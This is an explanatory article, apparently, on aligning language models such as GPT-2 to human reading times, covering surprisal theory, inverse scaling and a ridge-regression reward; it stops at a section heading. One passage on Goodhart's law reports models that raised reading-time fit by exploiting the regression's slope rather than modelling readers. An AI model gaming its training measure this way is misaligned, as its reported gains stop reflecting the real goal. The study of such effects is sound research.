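# Training language models to match human reading times: the cost to general prediction, and Goodhart's law

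## What does it mean to align a language model to reading data?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, based on the text so far. Human readers also seem to anticipate what comes next, and they spend longer on words they did not expect. Aligning a language model to reading data means fine-tuning it, or training the finished model further, so that the words it gives low probability are the ones people read slowly. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for doing this in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* and tried it on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They took the word "alignment" from work in which developers train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, whereas reading data contain only times in milliseconds.

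### Surprisal, perplexity and KL divergence

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it based on the preceding words. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits, and a word that was certain has 0 bits. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

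*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) computes the surprisal of each word in a well-known sentence, "the horse raced past the barn fell". The sentence is grammatical and means that somebody raced the horse past the barn, and the horse fell. But most people take "raced" as the main verb and stumble at the end, which is why linguists call it a garden-path sentence. Hale wrote a toy grammar with a six-word vocabulary, estimated the probabilities of its important rules from a sample of parsed newspaper text, and calculated each word's surprisal from its probability given the words before it.

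| Word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | 0 |
| horse | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| raced | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| past | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| the | 1.00 | 0 |
| barn | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| fell | 0.017 | 5.91 |

The average surprisal over the seven words is 1.17 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 2 to the power 1.17, or about 2.24. This means the grammar leaves roughly as much uncertainty at each step as a choice between 2.24 equally likely words. The perplexity is this low only because the vocabulary is tiny. When Hale used all the rules found in the newspaper sample on a similar sentence, "the banker told about the buy-back resigned", the word "banker" had a surprisal of 11.9 bits, and the average was 8.4 bits, a perplexity of about 350. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and language models are ordinarily trained by lowering their average surprisal on a very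 large body of text.

GPT-2 and its successors process text in pieces that often do not match whole words. For example, a model may split "the unbelievable consequences" into five or six pieces (Liu and Mei, 2026, *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*). A word's surprisal is the sum of its pieces' surprisals, because the probabilities multiply.

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the average extra surprisal from predicting with the wrong distribution. Suppose only two words can come next and each comes half the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average surprisal of 1 bit. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 1.74 bits, so the divergence is 0.74 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them usually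 changes its value.

### How researchers time reading

In an eye-tracking experiment a camera follows the reader's gaze across the text. The eyes do not glide. They rest on a word for a fraction of a second, jump to another, skip some words altogether and now and then go back. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used three measures that are standard in the field:

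- First fixation duration is the length of the first rest on a word.
- Gaze duration is the total time the eyes rest on the word when they first reach it, before they move to another word.
- Total fixation time also includes any later returns to the word.

Most work on surprisal, theirs included, focuses on gaze duration. The first fixation mainly reflects the effort of recognising the word, with little influence from context, while the total time includes looks back from later in the sentence, after the reader has seen words that a left-to-right language model has not yet processed. In the Provo Corpus, for which 84 people read 55 short paragraphs, Kiegeland and colleagues calculated a mean gaze duration of 164 milliseconds per word, with a standard deviation of 78. Individual readers vary a good deal, so researchers usually average over them before any analysis.

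In self-paced reading, the reader presses a button to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses, so no eye tracker is needed. Just and colleagues introduced the technique in 1982 in several variants. The variant that hides every word except the current one is the closest to natural reading, according to the documentation of WebExp, a tool for running such experiments. One drawback is spillover, in which button presses lag behind mental processing and part of the delay caused by a difficult word appears on the next word or two. Spillover also occurs in eye tracking, but to a lesser extent.

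### Surprisal theory and the human predictor

Hale proposed that the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) gave a more general reason to believe this. In Levy's account, a reader considers many analyses of an unfinished sentence at once, each with some probability. A new word rules out some of them, and the reader must move their probability to the rest. Levy equates the word's difficulty with the size of this shift, measured as the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one.

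In the horse sentence, the KL divergence at the last word equals that word's surprisal. Just before "fell", the analyses in which it comes next have about one sixtieth of the total probability. Once it arrives they have all of it, so each becomes sixty times as probable. The KL divergence is then the logarithm of sixty, or 5.91 bits, which is also the surprisal of "fell". Levy proved that the two quantities are equal for any word and any probabilistic grammar, as long as nothing outside the sentence changes at the same moment. Two grammars that give every word the same probability therefore lead to the same predicted difficulty, even if they assign different structures. This is why psychologists can use a model like GPT-2, which has no explicit grammar, in a theory about how people parse.

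Written as an equation, surprisal theory is

reading time = *a* + *b* × surprisal,

where *a* and *b* are constants (*a* can absorb the effects of word length and the like). There is a rival view, on which prediction gives the reader a head start in proportion to the word's probability. On that view it should hardly matter whether an unexpected word had one chance in a thousand or one in ten thousand, since neither gives a head start worth having. Under surprisal theory the difference costs as much time as the drop from one in ten to one in a hundred. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, compared the two on six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. A straight line in surprisal predicted unseen reading times clearly better than a straight line in probability. It also did better overall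 than curves that bend up or down, though by small margins and not in every dataset. Wilcox and colleagues, in their eleven languages, found that each additional bit of surprisal on a word goes with 2 to 4 milliseconds of additional gaze duration. Some other groups have reported curves, so the exact shape is still in dispute, but an approximately straight line is a reasonable working assumption. Surprisal is not the only thing that slows readers down, either. Shain and colleagues list word frequency and the distance between grammatically related words among the influences that may be separate from it.

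The surprisal in the equation is the reader's own. It comes from the human predictor, meaning the probabilities that a reader's mind, if the theory is right, gives to upcoming words. Researchers can't observe these probabilities directly. The closest they can get is to show people the beginning of a sentence and ask them to guess the next word, but this fails for improbable words, where measurements matter most for the theory. Shain and colleagues point out that matching the precision of a language model would require millions of guesses for each context. Researchers therefore substitute a language model's surprisals for the reader's and test how well they predict reading times. For two decades they did this with whatever model was available. Alignment instead adjusts the model to fit the reading times.

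### Reading-time fit

To say whether the adjustment has worked, one needs a score. Long words take more time to read than short ones, and rare words more than common ones, whatever the context. So researchers fit two linear regressions to the same reading times. The baseline regression has only the length and the frequency of each word to go on. The other has these and the word's surprisal. Each regression gives a probability density to every reading time actually observed, and reading-time fit is the average gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal:

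fit = average over words of [ log *f*(time | length, frequency, surprisal) − log *f*(time | length, frequency) ]

The average covers only words that were not used to fit the regressions. Researchers call the result delta log-likelihood or psychometric predictive power. A value of zero means that word length and frequency predict reading times no better when the model's surprisals are added.

Typical values are very small. Before any fine-tuning, the three sizes of GPT-2 that Kiegeland and colleagues tested had a fit to gaze durations of 0.006 to 0.008 nats per word on the Dundee Corpus of newspaper articles and 0.017 to 0.021 on Provo, with a third collection, ZuCo, in between. Wilcox and colleagues used mGPT, a larger multilingual model, and found values from 0.012 to 0.040 across their languages. If the regression's errors are normally distributed, 0.01 nats means that surprisal explains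 about 2 percent of the variance left unexplained by length and frequency. An effect of that size can be detected reliably over thousands of words, but it is a weak training signal, and a large percentage gain can still be small in absolute terms. For example, a 50 percent improvement on 0.006 nats is 0.003 nats.

The regression's constants are also fitted to the reading times. If a model's surprisals all doubled, the fitted slope would halve and the fit would not change. The fit therefore depends on the pattern of surprisals from word to word, whereas perplexity depends only on their absolute size.

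### Reasons for training on reading times, and two questions about the result

One reason to align a language model to reading data is to build a model of the reader. If we can't directly observe how people predict words, a language model that reproduces the observable effects may be the best available substitute, and psychologists could use it to test their theories more precisely than they can with a model trained on text alone. This is the main aim of Kiegeland and colleagues. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) tests surprisal theory in particular. The surprisals of ordinary language models account for only a tenth to a thirtieth of the delay that garden-path sentences cause, and several researchers had concluded that the theory cannot explain such sentences. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2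 on garden-path reading times to find out whether the surprisals of any neural language model could account for the delay.

The other reason is that training on reading times might produce a better model of language. Reading times reflect how people process text, so a model might learn something from them that it cannot learn from the text itself. Earlier studies had reported that training on eye movements or brain recordings improved performance on language tasks.

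Whatever the reason for aligning a model to reading data, two questions need separate answers: whether optimising the human measure makes the model worse at predicting text, its original objective, and whether the measure still reflects the human trait it stands for after a model has been trained to optimise it.

Harm to text prediction is easy to check by comparing a model's perplexity before and after alignment. Kiegeland and colleagues found that perplexity generally rose, but this alone does not mean that anything went wrong with reading-time fit as a measure. GPT-2 may assign a high probability to a rare name that surprises most readers. A model that perfectly copied human predictions would have to assign that name a low probability, so it could well have a higher perplexity than the original model even though its fit to reading times was genuine.

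The measure can also go wrong without making text prediction worse. In preliminary experiments, Yoshida and colleagues found that their models were raising the estimated reading times at the critical words of garden-path sentences by lowering the surprisal of the ordinary words around them. The regression took its slope from those ordinary words, so it needed a steeper slope to account for the same reading times, and this inflated the estimates at the critical words. The estimates moved closer to the human data for a reason unrelated to how people read the critical words. Lower surprisal on ordinary words is, if anything, better text prediction, so perplexity would not have revealed the problem. Yoshida and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the regression's constants to prevent it.

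Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy (a quantity that people measure and optimise in place of their actual goal) to stop tracking that goal once they optimise it. Whether the law applies to reading times depends on the goal. For someone who wants a model of the reader, reading-time fit is a proxy for closeness to the human predictor, and a rise in perplexity does not show that the proxy has failed, though it is direct evidence against the proxy for someone who wants a better model of language. Success is harder to check when the goal is to model the reader, because there is no human predictor available to compare the model with. Researchers have to use other evidence, for instance whether the improvement carries over to texts and readers that were not used in training.

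## Do models that predict text better also predict reading times better?

Models that predict text better also predict reading times better up to a point, after which the relation usually reverses. Researchers ran many language models, none trained on reading data, over texts with known reading times and compared each model's reading-time fit with its perplexity. Among small models with little training, the better text predictors also fit reading times better, but among large models with extensive training they tend to fit worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. GPT-2, the model in the alignment experiments, already shows the reversal. Its larger versions predict text better than its smallest version but predict reading times worse.

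### The early comparisons

Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared n-gram models with a recurrent neural network. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the n − 1 words before it, using counts of word sequences in a large text. A bigram model uses one preceding word, a trigram model uses two, and a unigram model relies on word frequency alone. Across the models they compared, the fit to reading times improved linearly as perplexity fell. Surprisal theory predicts this result if readers' predictions are close to the real statistics of the language, since a more accurate model would then also be closer to readers' predictions.

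Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained more than two dozen models on up to 42 million tokens (words or word pieces). These included 5-gram models, recurrent networks and Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Models with lower perplexity again fit reading times better, both for gaze durations and for self-paced reading. With the largest training set, the relation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

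Perplexity did not fully explain how well the models fit reading times, though. On the Dundee Corpus, the 5-gram models with the least training data had about twice the perplexity of the neural models but still fit reading times better on average. The researchers also measured the models' knowledge of grammar with 34 tests and found that it had no significant relation to the fit once they took perplexity into account.

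### The reversal

The first clear counterexample in English came from the four sizes of GPT-2, of which the largest fitted reading times worst. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, checked whether this was peculiar to GPT-2 by adding five models from the GPT-Neo family and eight from the OPT family, the largest with 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories Corpus, for which 181 people read ten stories, and go-past durations from the Dundee corpus. A go-past duration is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they move beyond it, including any rereading of earlier words.

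In all three families and on both datasets, the fit to reading times worsened with every increase in model size. The fit declined roughly linearly as log perplexity fell, and the slope was significant in five of the six cases. This trend did not always hold between families. OPT models had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of the same size but also fitted reading times better.

The models within each family had the same training data, so this comparison could not show whether the amount of data also matters. Oh and Schuler's (2023) companion study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied both the amount of data and model size using Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and their developers published copies saved during training. For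 most of the models, the fit to reading times peaked after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, then declined while perplexity kept falling. Model size made no systematic difference at the peak, but by the end of training each larger model fitted worse than the next smaller one.

Oh and Schuler also trained some much smaller models, the smallest of which had too little capacity to fit reading times well. When they plotted fit against log perplexity, models of every size fell on one continuous curve, which first rises and then falls as perplexity improves. This reconciles the two sets of findings, because the early studies used small models with little training, which fall on the rising part of the curve. The exact position of the peak is less certain, because the regressions did not include word frequency, and Oh and Schuler note that including it might move the peak.

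### Rare words and names

Oh and Schuler found that names were among the types of words on which the regression errors grew most with model size. After "Elvis", for example, a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, so the regression predicts a short reading time, but people take longer to read a name than an ordinary phrase such as "a singer". Other nouns and adjectives showed the same pattern. On these words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, a wider gap than on the text as a whole.

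The errors also spread to other words through the slope of the regression. Larger models have lower surprisals overall, so fitting the same reading times requires a steeper slope. The regression then overestimates reading times for words such as "might", which have nearly the same surprisal in large and small models.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size...*, argued that rare words explain why models that predict text better can predict reading times worse. They divided the words of four English datasets into five groups by frequency and included frequency in the baseline regression. The better models still predicted reading times worse, and on all four datasets this trend was steepest among the rarest fifth of words.

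In the saved copies of Pythia, models of every size mainly learned to predict frequent words for the first 256 steps. Progress on rarer words then improved the fit to reading times until about step 1,000. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting rare words, but their errors in predicting those words' reading times grew, fastest in the largest models. When Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose most in the larger models, which had evidently relied more on distant text. The larger models also had stronger associations between neighbouring words.

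Overconfidence does not explain why larger models predict reading times less well. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) reports that larger models are usually better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely match how often the words actually occur. A model can be right to be confident about a word that few readers would have guessed. Flattening the models' probabilities nevertheless improved the fit to reading times by up to 89 percent.

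The rare-word account attributes the effects of model size and training data to a single cause and identifies the words responsible. The evidence for it so far comes only from observing fully or partly trained models. A direct test would remove a model's knowledge of rare words and check whether its fit to reading times recovers.

### Superhuman memory

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory.

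Long-term memory covers what a model retains from its training data. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. A model with that much training is likely to predict the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", but many readers never knew the fact or have forgotten it. This part of the argument gives a reason for the rare-word findings. Oh and Linzen also cite work by Škrjanec and Demberg with expert readers in subjects such as biology or physics. Training a model on some textbook material from the subject improved its fit to these readers, but too much made the fit worse again.

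Short-term memory covers the text the model is currently processing. A Transformer can access every earlier word in its context, and this access doesn't fade with distance, so it can predict the return of a word that last occurred thousands of words before. In studies with repeated passages, models gave words probabilities close to one the second time a passage appeared. People predicted the repeated words less accurately, and their reading sped up less than expected for readers with verbatim memory. In several other studies, restricting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times.

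Oh and Linzen call the evidence "observational and preliminary". Most of the datasets consist of ordinary newspaper articles and stories, which do not vary what readers know or have to remember in any controlled way. Oh and Linzen propose timing people as they read factual sentences and then asking whether they knew each fact. If the memory account is right, a model that predicts "Tupelo" should make large errors in estimating reading times for readers who did not know the fact, and much smaller errors for the rest.

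### Resemblance to n-gram statistics

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics over two or three words. On this view, the fit declines because the models come to rely on more complex statistics instead.

Their reasoning starts from the speed of reading. The average gaze duration is under 250 milliseconds, and the eyes need 110 to 150 milliseconds to prepare a jump. They estimate that a reader starts preparing to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous word. Brain recordings suggest that the reader is then still activating the previous word's meaning and has not begun to integrate it into the sentence. Predictions that affect gaze duration must therefore often rest on an incomplete understanding of the context, perhaps on little more than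 the identity of the last word or two.

They tested the idea in three experiments.

- In the first, they took n-gram surprisals from six text collections, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, and correlated them with reading times in the Provo Corpus. Unigram and bigram surprisals had the highest correlations, and each longer n-gram did worse. More text did not harm the unigram and bigram correlations, which if anything rose slightly.
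- In the second, they followed the Pythia models through training. The models' correlation with reading times peaked at about the point where their surprisals most resembled n-gram surprisals.
- In the third, they added two more model families and GECO, a dataset of 14 people reading a novel.

To summarise the last two experiments, Michaelov and Levy calculated two correlations for each saved copy of each model: one between its surprisals and n-gram surprisals, and one between its surprisals and reading times. They then measured how closely these two numbers rise and fall together. For gaze duration the results were as follows, where 1 would mean perfectly in step:

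| Model family | Dataset | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

The bigram column is the highest in every row. Correlations this high are easier to get than they seem, because the copies of one model are not independent of each other, and any two quantities that rise early in training and then fall will be strongly correlated. Unlike reading-time fit, the correlations with reading times also don't adjust for word length and frequency, so some of the resemblance could come from frequency. The neural models at their best correlate slightly better with reading times than the n-grams do. Michaelov and Levy suggest that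 the networks may be better at estimating the probabilities of rare sequences, or that they capture something else about words, such as relatedness in meaning.

*Probing for Reading Times* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that early reading depends on shallow processing. It compares surprisal with the internal states of GPT-2 and the multilingual model mGPT as predictors of eye-tracking data from five languages. States from the early layers, where the network has done little processing, predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal did. Surprisal was the better predictor of total reading time. However, the best predictor varied by language.

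Michaelov and Levy do not claim that people use only n-grams. Readers are known to respond to more distant words, and more powerful language models better account for some brain responses to language.

### A phase transition in training

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, asked why the fit to reading times starts to worsen at two billion tokens. They attribute this to a change inside the network and consider the number a coincidence. A Transformer contains many attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. Fairly early in training, some heads specialise quite suddenly. Induction heads learn to copy, so if "A B" occurred earlier and A comes up again, they raise the probability of B. Other heads begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject.

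Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes, which changes when this transition happens, and compared them with three Pythia models. The transition came at around 64 million tokens in the small models they later examined head by head, and at two billion in Pythia. The peak in reading-time fit moved with the transition on three of four datasets. The exception was MECO, which has known errors. A model without attention heads showed no decline in fit.

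The researchers then tested for cause and effect by switching off one attention head at a time, but the results were inconsistent. In one Pythia model, disabling the copying heads tended to improve the fit to Dundee (a correlation of 0.7). Over half of the models and training stages showed no significant relation, and no relation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Suppressing the transition during training worked better. Aoyama and Wilcox added a penalty on attention between grammatically related words, and the resulting two-layer models generally ended up fitting reading times better than the ordinary ones. On Natural Stories, the strongest penalty eliminated the decline, but in many other cases the decline only became smaller. A penalty on copying had mixed effects. The grammatical penalty also lowered the models' scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model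 assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair than to the ungrammatical one.

The phase-transition account is compatible with the others, because specialised heads could allow a model to memorise rare words or use distant context. At around step 1,000 of Pythia's training, specialised heads appear, the resemblance to n-grams peaks, and performance on rare words starts to exceed the level that best matches human readers. Because these changes coincide, comparing Pythia's saved copies cannot show which of them is responsible.

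### Small models with a fleeting memory

Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, built a model with a more human memory and found that it predicted reading times worse. If superhuman memory caused the poor fit, such a model should have predicted them better.

They used a small version of GPT-2 with 13.7 million parameters and trained it on 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early childhood and by the age of 12. Much of the text was transcribed speech. In the fleeting-memory models, they multiplied each attention weight by a factor that depends on the distance *d* to the earlier token:

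factor = 1, if *d* < *E*

factor = 1 − [(*d* − *E* + 1) / (*n* − *E*)]^(1/(*eα*)), if *d* ≥ *E*

Here *E* is the length of a buffer in which memory is perfect, *n* is the length of the context, *e* is Euler's number and *α* sets the strength of the decay. In the main experiments *E* was 10 tokens and *α* was 2, which makes the exponent about 0.18. With these values, the factor drops sharply just past the buffer and more gradually after that.

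The decay improved text prediction only with the buffer. Without it, the decay disrupted even the spelling of words that the model processes in several pieces, and text prediction got slightly worse. Thamma and Heilbron trained ten pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights and the same order of training data, and differed only in memory. The table gives the average change that the decay produced.

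| Measure | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal on new text (nats per token) | −0.0135 | −0.0207 |
| BLiMP accuracy (percentage points) | +1.04 | +2.30 |
| Fit to self-paced reading, Natural Stories | −176 | −98 |
| Fit to gaze duration, Dundee | −17 | −18 |

The first row corresponds to a fall in perplexity of 1.3 and 2.0 percent. Two ordinary models that start from different random weights differ by about as much, but this fall was consistent across the pairs. The fit is the total change in log-likelihood over a whole dataset, so the numbers are not directly comparable to the per-word values given earlier. All four changes in fit were statistically significant, and a regression with different controls gave equivalent results.

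None of the explanations based on excess can easily account for this. The models were trained on far less text than the two billion tokens at which Pythia fitted reading times best. The models with perfect memory fitted better even though they too went through the smaller training set about 200 times, or about two billion words counting repeats. The models trained on 100 million words also fitted better than those trained on 10 million, especially on Dundee, so more data still helped at this scale.

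Thamma and Heilbron also checked whether the fleeting-memory models fit reading times worse because they had memorised rare words. If so, the fit should worsen most on rare words, and the regression should underestimate how long people spend on them. The fit did worsen most on rare words, but the regression did not underestimate their reading times, so the cause was not that the models made those words too predictable.

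The result also fits poorly with the other accounts. Oh and Linzen recommend a weaker memory for distant words, and a model that relies more on recent words should, if anything, behave more like an n-gram model. Two other groups have found that a bias towards recent words improves the fit to reading times, one of them after tuning the bias on reading times. Thamma and Heilbron think the difference probably lies in the method, since they fixed the decay in advance and applied it throughout training. Their experiment shows that a model can get better at predicting text and worse at predicting reading times without superhuman knowledge, so inverse scaling probably has more than one cause.

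### Beyond English

Most of this work is on English, though Kuribayashi and colleagues reported a similar turning point for both Japanese and English in 2021. The most thorough test in a language other than English is *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026). Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained five Pythia-style models on the same 30 billion tokens of Mandarin and tested 40 saved copies of each on three eye-tracking datasets. Participants read a detective novel in GECO-CN, news reports in HKP, and short encyclopedic passages in MECO. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood for gaze duration, averaged over the later part of training. Values can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the datasets differ in size.

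| Dataset | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (novel) | 990 | 1086 | 1206 | 1249 | 1322 |
| HKP (news) | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| MECO (encyclopedia) | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |

HKP and MECO show the reversal, but on GECO-CN, predictions of reading times improve steadily with model size. The same models produced both patterns, so whether a model is larger than the best size for predicting reading times depends partly on what people are reading, or on some other feature of the dataset.

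Zhu and colleagues used the contrast to test the n-gram account. After its peak, the largest model's resemblance to trigram statistics fell by 0.19 on both the novel and the news reports. The model's fit to gaze duration fell 27 percent from the peak on the news reports but only 1 percent on the novel. Moving away from n-gram statistics therefore does not by itself ruin the fit. The test is not conclusive, because the n-gram model came from Chinese Wikipedia, which may suit a novel poorly.

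Genre might explain the difference between the datasets, but only one of them, GECO-CN, is a novel, so the effect of genre can't be separated from that of its other features. The English GECO text is also a detective novel and does show inverse scaling, which further complicates the genre explanation.

### From comparing models to changing one

The falling part of the curve shows the fit to reading times getting worse as models get better at predicting text. It doesn't show how much perplexity would rise if a model were fine-tuned to improve that fit by a given amount. Fine-tuning on reading times starts from a model that has finished its ordinary training and changes it in a different direction, and there is no reason to suppose that this would return the model to an earlier, more human-like stage.

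The comparisons also don't suggest that perplexity alone determines how well a model fits reading times. The OPT models had lower perplexity and a better fit than GPT-2 models of the same size. The fleeting-memory models had lower perplexity but a worse fit than matched models without fleeting memory, at a scale where the two measures otherwise improve together. On the Chinese novel, better text prediction did not worsen the fit.

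The proposed causes also have different implications for training a model to match reading times. If the problem is mainly that large models predict names too well, a correction could be limited to names and leave most predictions unchanged. If reading times follow two-word statistics, the model would have to use much less context to match them closely, which would worsen its predictions far more generally. Correlations across models are compatible with both explanations.

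Two of the studies did intervene, by changing how small models learn from text. In both, BLiMP scores and reading-time fit generally moved in opposite directions. Aoyama and Wilcox's penalty on grammatical attention raised the fit and lowered the scores, and Thamma and Heilbron's memory decay did the reverse. But neither study trained models to improve the fit itself. Optimising the fit directly can raise it in ways that never arise in ordinary training, including some unrelated to human prediction, as Yoshida and colleagues found when their models exploited the slope of the regression. Finding out how direct optimisation affects perplexity requires training a model on reading times and measuring its perplexity before and after.

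## How is a language model trained to match reading times?

Kiegeland and colleagues train a language model through the same linear regression that psychologists use to score language models. Scoring leaves the model's surprisals fixed, but training changes them, because an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) to reduce the regression's errors.

### From a sentence to a reward

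GPT-2 first computes a surprisal for every word of a sentence, without access to earlier sentences. A word's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its pieces, but researchers have to choose which pieces to count as one word. For example, GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", and a full stop may or may not count as part of the word before it. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, argue that researchers should choose their units explicitly instead of defaulting to the model's word pieces.

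A regression then predicts each word's gaze duration, averaged over readers:

predicted time = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × surprisal + *β*₂ × unigram surprisal + *β*₃ × length

Unigram surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's overall frequency, and length is the number of letters in the word. The regression leaves out words that every reader skipped and words with no recorded frequency.

The frequencies come from wordfreq, a published collection of word counts, not from GPT-2. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, object to mixing sources like this. They measured how much the opening "The soup was seasoned with" lowers the surprisal of "salt" and "coriander" in mGPT, compared with each word's unigram surprisal. The reduction was almost the same for both words with wordfreq counts (11.7 and 11.5), but with frequencies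 estimated from mGPT itself it was 16.7 for "salt" and 22.9 for "coriander". The mismatch can also grow during alignment, because GPT-2's predictions change while the word counts stay the same.

The best coefficients have an exact formula. Let **X** be a table with one row per word and one column per predictor, including a column of ones for the constant, and let **ψ** be the list of gaze durations. The mean squared error is lowest where its derivative with respect to the coefficients is zero, which gives **X**ᵀ**X***β* = **X**ᵀ**ψ**. Kiegeland and colleagues add a small term and solve for the coefficients:

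*β*\* = (**X**ᵀ**X** + *ρ***I**)⁻¹ **X**ᵀ**ψ**

Here **I** is the identity matrix and *ρ* is 0.00001. The extra term ensures that the matrix has an inverse even if, say, two predictors are proportional to each other. Statisticians call this method ridge regression. Because the solution is a formula, one can calculate how it responds to a small change in any surprisal. For this reason, *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2018) had already used ridge regression as a step in training a neural network to learn new tasks from a few examples.

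The reward is the mean squared error with its sign reversed:

*r* = −(1/*N*) × sum over words of (observed time − predicted time)²

where *N* is the number of words. If the regression's errors are normally distributed, raising this reward also raises reading-time fit on the same words, since the baseline regression does not depend on GPT-2. The changes involved are small. A mean squared error of 4,000 means that predictions are typically off by about 63 milliseconds, and improving the fit by 0.003 nats would lower it only to about 3,976.

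### Which words become more probable

The gradient of the reward shows how each surprisal should change. Let *e* be a word's residual, its observed time minus its predicted time. Then

change in reward per bit of added surprisal = (2/*N*) × *β*₁ × *e*

Changing a surprisal also changes the best coefficients, but for a small step this makes almost no difference. The coefficients already minimise the error, so the error is flat around them. (The ridge term makes this slightly inexact, but *ρ* is tiny.)

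The slope *β*₁ is normally positive. If people read a word faster than the regression predicts, *e* is negative and the reward rises when the word's surprisal falls, so training makes the word more probable. If they read it more slowly than predicted, *e* is positive and training makes the word less probable.

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, then converts these changes in surprisal into changes in the weights. If GPT-2 splits a word into several pieces, training pushes each piece's surprisal equally in the same direction, because the word's surprisal is the sum of the pieces' surprisals. The model uses the same weights in every context, so changing them for one word also affects predictions elsewhere.

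Ordinary training raises the log probability of every word in the text with equal weight. The reading-time gradient has the same form, except that each word's weight is proportional to −*β*₁*e*. Because the regression includes a constant, its residuals sum to zero, so the positive and negative weights cancel out over the sentence.

### A four-word example

Suppose that four words have surprisals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits and gaze durations of 200, 240, 230 and 290 milliseconds. For simplicity, leave out frequency and length. The average surprisal is 5 bits and the average duration is 240 milliseconds. The slope is the sum of the products of the two sets of deviations from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared surprisal deviations:

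slope = (120 + 0 − 10 + 150) / (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 260 / 20 = 13 milliseconds per bit

The constant is 240 − 13 × 5 = 175 milliseconds.

| Word | Surprisal (bits) | Observed (ms) | Predicted (ms) | Residual (ms) | Change in reward per added bit (ms²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 201 | −1 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 240 | 227 | +13 | +84.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 230 | 253 | −23 | −149.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 290 | 279 | +11 | +71.5 |

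The squared residuals are 1, 169, 529 and 121, so the mean squared error is 205 and the reward is −205. Word 3 has the strongest gradient. People read it 23 milliseconds faster than predicted from its surprisal, so training makes it more probable.

Lowering word 3's surprisal from 6 bits to 5 doubles its probability from 1/64 to 1/32. The best slope is now 14.4 milliseconds per bit, the predicted reading time for word 3 falls to 243.6 milliseconds, and the mean squared error drops by 127 to 78. That drop is somewhat less than the 149.5 in the table, because the gradient predicts the change exactly only for very small steps. Lowering the surprisal to 4 bits reduces the error further, to 18, but at 2 bits the error is back up to 113, because word 3 is then as predictable as word 1 even though people spend 30 milliseconds longer on it.

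### Fitting the regression to one sentence at a time

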